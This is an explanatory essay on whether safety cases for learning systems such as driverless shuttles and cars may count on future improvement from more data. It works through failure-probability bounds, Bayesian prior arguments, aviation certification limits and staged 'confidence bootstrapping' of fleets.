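# Safety cases that count on an AI system improving with more data

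## What it means for a safety case to rely on future improvement

In a safety case, a developer sets out evidence and a structured argument to show that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Developers in nuclear power, aviation and defence write safety cases before large decisions, such as whether to license a plant or put a vehicle into service, and a regulator or other reviewer then looks for faults. The reviewer presumes the system unsafe until the developer's argument shows otherwise. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics argued that design rules alone did not push developers to examine the safety of the whole system. Other critics have since complained that safety cases create false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical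 evidence on whether they work, though most practitioners think they do.

Machine-learning systems are harder to assess because their developers retrain them on data collected in use, so the system a reviewer examines in January may be replaced by March. Some safety cases rely partly on the expectation that data from operation will make the failure-rate estimate more precise or improve the system itself. Engineers and regulators disagree about whether, and on what conditions, a developer may count that improvement before it happens.

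### A small example

Suppose a driverless shuttle carries staff between two hospital buildings, in daylight, at no more than 15 miles an hour. The safety case concerns the probability of a harmful event, called the mishap, which here is a collision that injures someone. The operator claims that the chance of a mishap on any one trip is below 1 in 1,000. Engineers call this chance the probability of failure on demand, or pfd, where a "demand" is one use of the system. The operator offers a log of 3,000 trips without an injury as evidence. To connect the log to the claim, the operator has to argue that the log is accurate, that future trips will resemble the logged ones, and that a shuttle with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 or worse would probably have hurt someone by now.

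*Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) describes a notation made up of claims, arguments and evidence, and its sample claims include a pfd "less than X". A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or an inference in the case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems at the British consultancy Adelard, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as video of the shuttle repeatedly failing to detect wheelchairs. An undercutting defeater removes support for the claim without showing that it is false. For example, if all 3,000 trips took place in summer, the log gives no grounds for thinking the shuttle is safe on ice, although it may be.

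The operator could answer the objection about ice by limiting the claim to summer or by testing the shuttle on ice first. A more tempting reply is that running the shuttle through the winter will provide the missing data, and the shuttle will improve as a result.

### Three things that data can improve

That reply bundles together better knowledge, a better shuttle and better safeguards, which do quite different things for the people on the route.

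More data can improve what the operator knows about a shuttle without changing the shuttle itself. After 300 trips without a mishap, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no more than about 1 in 100. After 3,000 such trips, the limit falls to about 1 in 1,000. A limit of this kind, with its stated level of confidence, is a performance bound. If the true pfd was 1 in 5,000 all along, it is still 1 in 5,000 on trip 3,001, and a pedestrian who steps out in front of the shuttle is no safer than before. The tighter bound can help indirectly if someone acts on the trip record, for instance by withdrawing a shuttle with a bad one. It can also lead to more injuries. An operator who takes the better bound as grounds for ten times as many trips should expect ten times as many mishaps, and whether that is a loss overall depends on what the extra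 trips replace.

The operator gathers footage of every hard stop, adds it to the training data and installs a new version. Retraining was meant to lower the probability of failure on demand and probably has, but nobody yet knows by how much, and it may have raised it. A version that brakes more reliably for cyclists may also brake for their shadows, which could cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and colleagues expect developers to rerun tests after retraining to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. These regression tests catch large drops in performance but are poor at detecting changes in the rate of rare failures. For example, a test that replays a thousand ordinary trips cannot reliably distinguish a version that fails once in 2,000 trips from one that fails once in 4,000.

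Data can also improve the safeguards around the learned component. The Adelard templates include a design in which separate guards watch the environment, the health of the equipment and the vehicle's behaviour, and trigger a recovery action when something is wrong. An operator might learn from a season of logs that the shuttle's cameras do badly in low sun, and could then suspend service at those hours without changing the neural network. This is often the easiest kind of improvement to argue for, because a shuttle that is out of service cannot hit anyone, however the network would have behaved. A guard's benefit is less certain once retraining begins. Strigini's 2021 lecture slides, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, point out that this benefit depends on which dangerous situations the main system produces. After retraining, the network's errors may occur in situations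 that the guard does not cover. Strigini therefore wants any case that permits learning after deployment to include an argument that the learning does not make the guards less effective.

### What mishap-free use can establish

The figures for the shuttle come from a short derivation. Write *p* for the pfd, and assume that *p* stays the same from trip to trip and that the trips are independent. The chance of one trip without a mishap is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* such trips in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. To get a bound at 95% confidence, find the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

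(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Had the pfd been any higher than this, the run would have contained at least one mishap with a probability above 95%.

| Mishap-free trips (*n*) | Exact 95% bound on the pfd | 3/*n* | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.00994 | 0.01 | about 1 in 100 |
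| 3,000 | 0.000998 | 0.001 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.0000999 | 0.0001 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Tightening the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trips. A single mishap raises the bound from 3/*n* to roughly 4.7/*n*, so an operator who has one needs about 4,700 trips, instead of 3,000, to support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as one demand. It used the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as its benchmark. Three divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is about 275 million, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. At 50% confidence, which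 the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the same formula gives about 64 million miles, and at 99% it gives about 420 million.

Kalra and Paddock stress that 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes a fleet that kills nobody. A fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet matches that rate. The rarest and most serious outcomes therefore take the most miles to test, and they are usually the ones a safety case is about.

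Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure of 275 million. Waymo's most serious crash category combines deaths with serious injuries, and its figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. That is strong evidence about serious crashes in general, but it does not establish a run of 275 million miles without a death, which RAND's test requires. A single *p* also does not describe a fleet whose maker keeps changing it. In July 2026, Waymo was adapting its sixth-generation driving system to a new Hyundai vehicle. The company uses the mileage as a retrospective check and judges readiness by its safety case.

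The assumption that nothing changes is false for most learning systems. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had reworked RAND's problem still defended calculations based on it. He argued that if the evidence cannot support a claim even when everything stays constant, the claim is overoptimistic. He also objected that RAND ignored what the developer knew about the car before it was driven.

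Bayesian reasoning is the usual way to include that knowledge. Prior confidence is the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing new evidence, and posterior confidence is the probability afterwards. (The 95% in the table is instead how often the method would catch a system worse than the bound.) Suppose the shuttle's designers know that its pfd is either 1 in 10,000, if the emergency brake works as intended, or 1 in 500, if it does not. A thousand trips without a mishap have a probability of about 90% in the good case and 14% in the bad one. If the designers began with 50% confidence in the good case, they should end with 87%. If they began with 10%, the same log should bring them to only 43%. The result therefore depends heavily on the prior, which engineers can rarely specify in full. Some of them use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the most pessimistic result that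 the specified part of a prior allows.

### Where the future enters a real case

The Adelard templates, which the research laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence commissioned, explicitly cover a system's future safety. Their main claim is that the system is acceptably safe, meaning that it meets its safety requirements well enough for the responsible officials to sign it off. To support this, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the requirements capture all the necessary safety behaviour, and they then split the case into two claims, that the system meets its requirements at deployment and that it will meet them in the future. The future claim deals with monitoring, maintenance and operation in service, and a separate template covers changes to the system. Both claims have to hold. A developer cannot use promised improvements to fill a gap in the deployment claim, because the future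 claim is about preserving a level of safety that the deployment claim has already established.

Section 5.3.3 of the templates doesn't quite fit that split. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that, for a novel system, it might be appropriate to assess whether early operation under restrictions could significantly raise confidence that the risk is tolerable, and whether "this period of increased risk was acceptable". They add that this would probably require quantitative modelling of how confidence and claim interact, but they refer to earlier papers and don't build a model.

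The "increased risk" at the start is an average over what the operator does not know, since an unchanged shuttle is no more dangerous in its first month than in its sixth. With even odds between the two values above, the average pfd begins at about 1 in 950 and falls to about 1 in 2,900 after 1,000 trips without a mishap. That fall is relevant to a decision to continue. But people are exposed to the risk during the first 1,000 trips, which carry about one expected mishap at the starting odds. Restrictions such as the 15-mile-an-hour limit matter because they reduce the harm while the operator finds out which value is true.

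The templates also list "Deploy in limited capacity to gain confidence" as a possible answer to three defeaters in the requirements part of the case. One of these defeaters is an inability to find practicable design controls for the learned component. Limited deployment looks like a weak answer to it unless the limits themselves keep the risk low, because gaining confidence does not supply the missing controls. The same entry also lists not deploying at all as an alternative.

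For general-purpose AI, future improvement can undermine a safety case. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case whose central argument is that the system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument gets weaker as the system improves, so the sketch includes a buffer for a year of expected capability gains. The developer has to write a new case once the gains exceed that buffer.

### What divides the views

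Much of the disagreement is about whether more data predictably reduces dangerous failures. A developer who could forecast the shuttle's probability of failure on demand after training on data from another 10,000 trips could include that number in the safety case for the reviewer to challenge. Without such a forecast, the case contains only an intention to improve. Average error is relatively easy to measure and extrapolate, but the failures that injure people may be too rare to show up in the average.

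People also disagree about whether old evidence covers a new version. Strigini describes a vehicle with a long accident-free record that receives an upgrade meant to make it safer. He thinks it would be crazy to treat the upgraded vehicle as having no experience, but he does not think it is obvious how much the record proves. If the shuttle makes 500 trips a month and every monthly retraining resets the count to zero, the operator can never claim a bound better than about 1 in 170, however many years the service runs. But if the old trips count in full, the operator can claim the earlier versions' good record for a bad update as soon as it is installed.

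When a safety case relies on future improvement, the people who bear the early risk may get little of the benefit. Staff who cross the hospital grounds in the first winter are exposed to a shuttle that has never driven on ice, while most of the benefit of what the operator learns goes to the operator and to people in later winters. Restrictions, a human attendant or a slower expansion of the service would reduce the risk to the first group, but the operator would gather data more slowly. People who disagree about whether to allow early deployment often accept the same figures but differ over whether it is fair to expose the first group to risk for the benefit of others, and over who is entitled to agree to it.

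## The view that only the system as it stands may be counted

On the strictest view of safety cases, a developer may claim credit only for the version about to enter service, and only on existing evidence, because improving a shuttle next year cannot undo an injury it causes this winter.

Part of the reason is that a reviewer cannot test a promise. She can audit a trip log or rerun an experiment, but a plan to retrain the shuttle in the spring has no results yet. The plan also comes from the party that wants permission to deploy, and by the time anyone can tell whether it worked, the shuttle will have been running for months.

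A promise to improve the system is also a promise to replace a tested version with an untested one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can do "unbounded" harm to a safety-critical program. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Engineers can carry some old evidence over to a new version, but they need a separate argument that the new version is probably no worse.

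Even a long record of improvement does not show that the latest version of a system is safe. Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as people find and remove its faults, and statisticians have models that extrapolate it. In *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's reports of human drivers taking over from the car. The models predicted future takeovers well, and Zhao and colleagues recommend them for planning road tests, but advise against using them to decide whether a car is safe. The failure rate can trend downward despite an occasional bad update, but the car's current safety depends on the latest update. If that update has made the car much worse, the model will keep predicting improvement until the next failure.

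### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation has the best-known example of a safety target too strict to demonstrate by testing. American and European rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of an aircraft type. Engineers translate this into a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*).

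The target is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which implies that the fleet flies about 100 million hours, or 3,300 hours per aircraft per year. Over that period, a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure, and an aircraft has many such systems.

With hours in place of trips, the 3/*n* rule gives the amount of testing needed for 95% confidence:

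*n* ≈ 3/10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure

A single aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years. The fleet of 1,000, with each aircraft flying 3,300 hours a year, would take about 900 years. Thirty years of flying by the whole fleet with a perfect record would support a bound of only 3 in 100 million per hour, thirty times weaker than the target.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian version, which gives the chance of surviving a stated period of future use. They start with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability of getting through another *t* hours is

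*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of completing a 10-hour mission without one is 99%. The chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is only 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Likewise, a billion failure-free hours give an even chance of a billion more. A 95% chance requires a failure-free record nineteen times as long as the period ahead.

Debugging doesn't solve the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper also from 1993, Butler and Finelli set a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. If a program only just met it, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli asked whether a reliability growth model could shorten the testing enough. They took data from an earlier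 experiment in which one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure probability about fourfold.

A flight computer that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so the target is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The trend reaches that level after 23 repairs. But nobody can repair a fault until it appears, and the 23rd would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures favor the developer, since they assume that a trend seen over six repairs continues for another seventeen.

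Repairs also help less over time, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini present test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Some large systems eventually stopped getting more reliable, because a new fix was as likely to do harm as good.

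Redundancy doesn't solve the problem, because programmers writing separate versions of a program tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If three teams each write a version and the computer takes a majority vote, the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. With failure probabilities of one in a million each, and complete independence, the vote would fail about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would produce. Testers also couldn't confirm independence at the levels that matter. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

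These limits do not apply to every system. Butler and Finelli consider a program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each. They calculate that testing it against the same target would take about 16 months. Testing the hospital shuttle's claim of 1 in 1,000 per trip takes only 3,000 trips. The strict view is most limiting when the tolerable failure rate is very low and tests run no faster than real use.

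### What regulators accept instead

Western aviation regulators keep the target of 10⁻⁹ but do not ask developers to demonstrate it for design faults, which include all software faults. Bishop and colleagues explain that developers need only show that they followed high-quality practices, currently those in the guidance document DO-178C. Littlewood and Strigini scathingly paraphrased an earlier version of the document as accepting that nobody could prove the required probability and so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some readers called this a caricature. But *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British authority that certified the Airbus A320, as admitting that there were limits to what the authority could establish about the aircraft's software "to a fully verifiable level".

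Britain's nuclear regulator asks for an argument with two legs. The first, "production excellence", covers how well the developer built the system. The second consists of independent measures to build confidence, including statistical testing. This approach is more demanding, but a nuclear plant has several layers of protection, so no single layer usually has to meet a target as strict as aviation's. Littlewood and Strigini cite British draft guidance from 1991 under which nobody could assume a pfd better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure.

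Both regulators look at work that the developer has already done, so both are compatible with the strict view. The aviation approach relies much more on the assumption that careful development produces safe software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that after twenty years there was still little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices worked. Engineers who used the international standard IEC 61508 could not agree on what they could claim by following it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

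A serious fault can get through careful work. NASA called off the Space Shuttle's first launch attempt in April 1981 because the backup computer could not synchronise with the four primary ones. Earlier software changes had introduced a timing fault that appeared only occasionally, and testing had missed it. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after lift-off. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, and one value grew too large for the space the program allowed. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists Ariane 5 among the failures that often arise when components meet their own requirements but interact in ways nobody foresaw.

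Two cases are too few to show how often careful development fails, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the safety record of commercial aircraft justifies the way regulators certify them. With both the Shuttle and Ariane 5, the trouble came from a change. Engineers had altered the Shuttle's software, and they had moved Ariane 5's software from an earlier rocket. They could not have foreseen the trouble from the software's good record before the change.

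### What prior evidence buys

The strict view allows a developer to count what it knew before the road test, provided this knowledge is about the present vehicle. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much such knowledge can reduce the testing required. Their benchmark is the American death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, for which Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million miles without a death. Suppose the developer has 90% prior confidence that its car is at least 100 times safer than the benchmark, and has no justified opinion about how the remaining 10% is distributed.

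Conservative Bayesian inference then treats the good car as exactly 100 times safer than the benchmark and the bad car as only just worse than it, since a car that narrowly fails is the hardest to expose by driving. The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1. After *n* miles without a death, they are

9 × exp[(1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) *n*]

A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Solving for *n* gives ln(19/9) divided by 1.079 × 10⁻⁸, or about 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. But a developer with only 10% prior confidence starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, considerably more than their figure.

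The argument then depends on whether the 90% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a formula for trusting a development method on its record. An observer who starts with no opinion, and sees the method succeed in *n* projects out of *n*, should put the chance of success in the next one at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give exactly 90%, but nobody has such a record. Each success would have to be a car model with a proven death rate of about 1 in 9 billion miles, and proving that by driving would take some 27.5 billion miles without a death for each model.

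Zhao and colleagues suggest a more practical source of confidence, the simple safety subsystem that many driverless cars have for bringing the car to a stop. Engineers may be able to verify this subsystem by conventional methods because it need not use machine learning. Strong prior confidence is therefore possible in principle, but the developer still has to show that the subsystem catches the dangerous situations the rest of the car creates.

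### Systems that learn

In a report revised in June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby take this reliance on simple subsystems much further. They argue that assurance in conventional engineering comes mainly from understanding how a system works. That understanding gives engineers confidence that few faults remain, and a feasible amount of testing then adds to that confidence. Developers of machine-learning systems arrive at the system's behaviour by experiment, on a limited set of examples, and cannot explain its inner workings in the detail required. Bloomfield and Rushby consider assurance based on understanding infeasible for AI at present and call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

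Their answer is to place as little trust as possible in the learned component and surround it with guards, ideally ones that use no machine learning. This is easy for an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace, because an ordinary navigation system can check its position and an ordinary guidance system can take over if it strays. A developer can sometimes redesign the task to make such a guard possible, for instance by giving a shuttle bus its own track, away from pedestrians and traffic.

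A car on a public road is harder to guard, because the guard also has to recognise what is around the car. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its sensors classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so the software never determined her path. Developers now have better methods for combining sensor data, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

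If a safety case gives the neural network no credit, later improvements to the network add nothing to the case. Retraining can still weaken the case if, as Strigini warned, it makes the guards less effective. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that other engineers claim credit for careful training and testing of the network, and they describe a spectrum between that approach and their own. They are also less strict than the view set out here, since they accept that a developer with justified prior confidence may start small and expand if the system's record is clean.

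### When only use can supply the evidence

The obvious objection is that this standard requires evidence a developer can get only by operating the system. If the regulator will not license a driverless car without hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and nobody can drive those miles without a licence, the car stays off the road even if it would have saved lives. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 1993 that some very reliable systems exist. American telephone exchanges, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But Littlewood and Strigini thought that the makers of an ultra-reliable system could not know they had succeeded until after "a very great deal of operational use".

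Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop that also supports repairing systems in service. In the model, finding and fixing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect.

Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2011 that society can choose to set a less stringent requirement, at least for the early part of a system's life. They said it should make that choice openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk, rather than stretch the technical evidence to support a stricter claim. The choice may be easy for some systems. Their 1993 paper gives the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. Designers can also build systems so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable.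 Bloomfield and Rushby think some learning by doing is acceptable with new technologies where society can tolerate and recover from failures, but not where the harm would be irreversible.

The reply is sound with regard to evidence, because the present version still has to meet the lower requirement on its own record. But it may not keep future improvement out of the decision. A regulator who accepts 1 in 500 for the shuttle's first winter only because she expects 1 in 10,000 by the second has counted the improvement. To avoid that, she would have to find 1 in 500 acceptable for as long as the permission lasts, and let the permission lapse if the better version never comes.

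## Counting growing evidence about an unchanged system

A developer can meet the strict view halfway by leaving the system alone and expanding its use in stages. At each stage, the developer asks only for as much further operation as the record so far will support. This is confidence bootstrapping: mishap-free operation on a small scale justifies operation on a larger one, which supplies the evidence for a larger one still. (It has nothing to do with the statistical method of resampling data, which has the same name.)

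Makers of driverless cars already expand in roughly this way, but intuition is a poor guide to how fast they should expand. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) gives the practice a mathematical form, and a fuller 2022 version by Bishop and colleagues covers whole fleets over their working lives. The aim is to calculate how likely a fleet is to get through a stated amount of further use without a mishap, rather than to show that the pfd is below some tiny number. An official deciding about next year needs to know that likelihood, and a claim about one year takes far less evidence than a claim about a death rate of 1 in 100 million miles.

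### A prior chance that nothing is wrong

The calculation comes from *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013). It starts with a prior probability *P* that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap in its intended use, which would make its pfd exactly zero. Mechanical breakdowns and other people's recklessness count separately. *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) had described two opposed camps of software assessors: a "statistical" camp that wanted every reliability claim to rest on realistic testing or operation, and a "perfectionist" camp that wanted convincing signs that the software had no faults. The prior *P* lets assessors include the perfectionists' evidence in a statistical calculation.

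Suppose the hospital gives the shuttle its own fenced track and fits a simple guard that stops it whenever anything is in the way. The engineers check the guard exhaustively and estimate a 90% chance that the shuttle has no dangerous fault. The shuttle then completes 3,000 trips without a mishap, and the operator wants to run 15,000 more.

Nobody knows how often the shuttle would fail in the other 10% of cases. Call that unknown pfd *q*, and write *n* for the number of past trips and *m* for the number of future ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of no mishap in the future trips is

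[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*n*+*m*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*]

Now let *x* = (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is the chance that a faulty shuttle would have produced the clean record, and let *r* = *m*/*n*, the ratio of future to past operation. The expression becomes

(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(1+*r*)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*)

The result depends on *q* in a slightly surprising way:

| pfd if the shuttle is faulty | Chance that a faulty shuttle has a clean record so far | Probability of a fault, given the record | Overall chance of a mishap in the next 15,000 trips |
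|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.25% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 8,100 | 69% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 10% | 0.15% |

The most worrying faults are rare enough to have gone unnoticed for 3,000 trips but common enough to appear in the next 15,000. A fault that causes frequent mishaps would have caused one by now. A fault that causes one mishap in a million trips is probably still there, but it is unlikely to matter over the next 15,000.

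Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever *q* gives the lowest probability of mishap-free operation. To find it, set the derivative with respect to *x* to zero, which gives

(1 + *r*)*x*^*r* + *r*[(1 − *P*)/*P*]*x*^(1+*r*) = 1

At that value of *x*, the probability of no mishap is (1 + *r*)*x*^*r*. With *P* = 0.9 and *r* = 5, *x* is about 0.6902, and 6 × 0.6902⁵ is 0.94. The operator can therefore be at least 94% confident of completing the 15,000 trips without a mishap, whatever the faulty shuttle's pfd might be.

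This derivation assumed a single possible pfd for the faulty shuttle, although the engineers might think many values possible. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that a spread of values cannot make the forecast worse. Any spread can be replaced with the one value that gives the same overall chance of the clean record, so the record is equally strong evidence about whether there is a fault. But this replacement removes the faulty shuttles that hardly ever fail, which were also the most likely to survive the future trips, so the forecast can only get worse or stay the same.

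An engineer who does not know *q* might instead treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This assumption makes the forecast much more optimistic, even though it implies that an average faulty shuttle would fail on half its trips. A shuttle that failed so often would almost certainly have failed by now, so the clean record almost rules out a fault. The chance of a mishap in the next 15,000 trips is then about 3 in 100,000, some 2,000 times lower than the worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo make the same comparison to show how much a forecast can depend on a prior that nobody had reason to believe.

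They also warn against reusing one worst case in another calculation. Suppose the shuttle runs for a year without a mishap and the engineer works out the worst case for a second year. That calculation also gives a 94.9% probability that the shuttle has no fault. If she uses that as her new *P* and, after a second clean year, counts only that year's trips, she will claim 96.3% confidence in the next ten years. The correct calculation starts from the original 90%, counts both years and gives 94.0%. The worst *q* changes with the period ahead, so she has to start from the original prior at every stage.

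The worst-case probability of no mishap never falls below *P*, however far ahead the operator looks, because a shuttle without a fault never fails. This is much better than having no prior opinion. After a clean year, Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion has only 50% confidence in another clean year, while an observer who starts with *P* = 0.5 has at least 83%.

Strigini and Povyakalo apply this to aviation's rule on catastrophic failures. If engineers were 90% confident that some flight software had no fault that could cause a catastrophe, they think that alone would satisfy the rule. But there would still be a 10% chance that the software had such a fault, in which case it might fail on one flight in a hundred, and they doubt that regulators or the public would accept that risk. The developer would also need some evidence that the software rarely fails even if it is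 faulty, but this could be far less evidence than 3 billion hours of flying would provide.

The method is most useful when engineers can test a system faster than it will be used in service. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a protection system that will face 100 demands in its life and has already passed 1,000 realistic tests. With *P* = 0.9, the formula gives at least 99.6% confidence in a life without failure. Even with *P* = 0.5, it gives 97.4%. Road vehicles rarely have this advantage, because their makers want the fleet to drive much further than the test cars did.

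### How far ahead the record reaches

Bishop and colleagues turn the calculation round. They fix the confidence that a decision-maker requires, and find the largest amount of future operation for which it still holds. They call this amount the confidence horizon and write it as *k* times past operation. These rows from their table show the *P* that each horizon requires:

| Horizon as a multiple of past operation (*k*) | *P* needed for 90% confidence | *P* needed for 95% | *P* needed for 99% |
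|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Bishop and colleagues first illustrate *k* = 5 with a *P* of 0.9, treating 94% as close enough to 95%. But at a strict 95%, a *P* of 0.9 supports a horizon of only about three times past operation. According to the table, a horizon of five times past operation needs a *P* of 0.92.

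The last row shows how much the result depends on the prior. An operator who wants 95% confidence in a hundred times the operation seen so far needs to have been almost 95% confident before the first trip. Clean running adds the most confidence when the prior is weaker and the horizon shorter. It can raise confidence from 82% to 95% when the future operation equals the operation seen so far, or from 50% to 95% when it is a fifth as much.

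Before the first trip there is no record, and the worst case is *P*. A fleet with *P* = 0.92 therefore starts below the 95% required at its later stages. Bishop and colleagues assume that developers, operators or regulators already have good reason to expect no mishap over some short initial period, because otherwise they would not let the system start.

In Strigini's example, one vehicle runs for a year, which supports a horizon of five vehicle-years. Five vehicles then run for another year, bringing the total to six vehicle-years and the horizon to 30. Each stage multiplies total operation by six, so the fleet can grow exponentially at constant confidence.

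An operator who believes *P* is 0.92 also believes that the chance of a mishap ever happening is at most 8%, however large the fleet becomes, so the 5% risk taken at each stage doesn't add up without limit. But if the system does have a fault, rapid growth means that many more people will be using it when the fault appears.

### Fleets that keep growing

The horizon is an amount of operation, such as 600 vehicle-months. An official needs to know how long that will last in calendar time, and a bigger fleet uses it up sooner. If the fleet size stays constant and *k* = 5, two clean months support the next ten.

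Now suppose that vehicles enter service at a steady rate and none retire. The number in service grows in proportion to time *t*, so total operation grows in proportion to *t*². The horizon ends when total operation reaches *k* + 1 times its present amount. Elapsed time will then have grown by a factor of √(*k* + 1), so the horizon in calendar time is

(√(*k* + 1) − 1) × *t*

For *k* = 5, this is 1.45*t*. After one year of steady production, the fleet has a horizon of almost a year and a half, compared with five years for a constant fleet. With *k* = 3 the factor is exactly 1, and with *k* = 10 it is 2.32. The rate of production makes no difference as long as it is steady, because building vehicles twice as fast also doubles the rate at which the fleet gathers evidence.

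The difficulty comes when production speeds up. Bishop and colleagues work through the history of a vehicle for a restricted site such as a mine or factory, with *P* = 0.92 and *k* = 5. Five vehicles run for 24 months, which makes 120 vehicle-months and earns a horizon of 600. If the fleet stayed at five vehicles, that would last ten years. But from month 24, ten new vehicles enter service every month. In the next *s* months, the original five will add 5*s* vehicle-months and the new ones 5*s*², so the horizon ends when

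5*s* + 5*s*² = 600

The solution is a horizon of about 10.5 months. It shrinks further, to just under 10 months about six weeks later, because the new vehicles at first use up future operation faster than they add to the record. It then recovers, reaching 20 months a year after production began.

An operator who knew the production plan from the start should never have counted on ten years. With the planned vehicles included, the horizon's peak during the pilot is about 21 months, reached less than six months in, and the horizon falls to about 13 months by month 20.

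Bishop and colleagues reduce the drop by limiting production to three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that. The horizon then never falls below 15.4 months, which gives decision-makers five more months to respond before their confidence runs out. However, the operator has 41 vehicles in service at month 36 instead of the 125 in the original plan.

A sudden expansion matters less when it follows a long record. In another of their examples, a factory produces vehicles at a steady rate for five years and then quadruples its output. The horizon falls from 7.2 years to 4.5 but is back at 7.2 by year eight.

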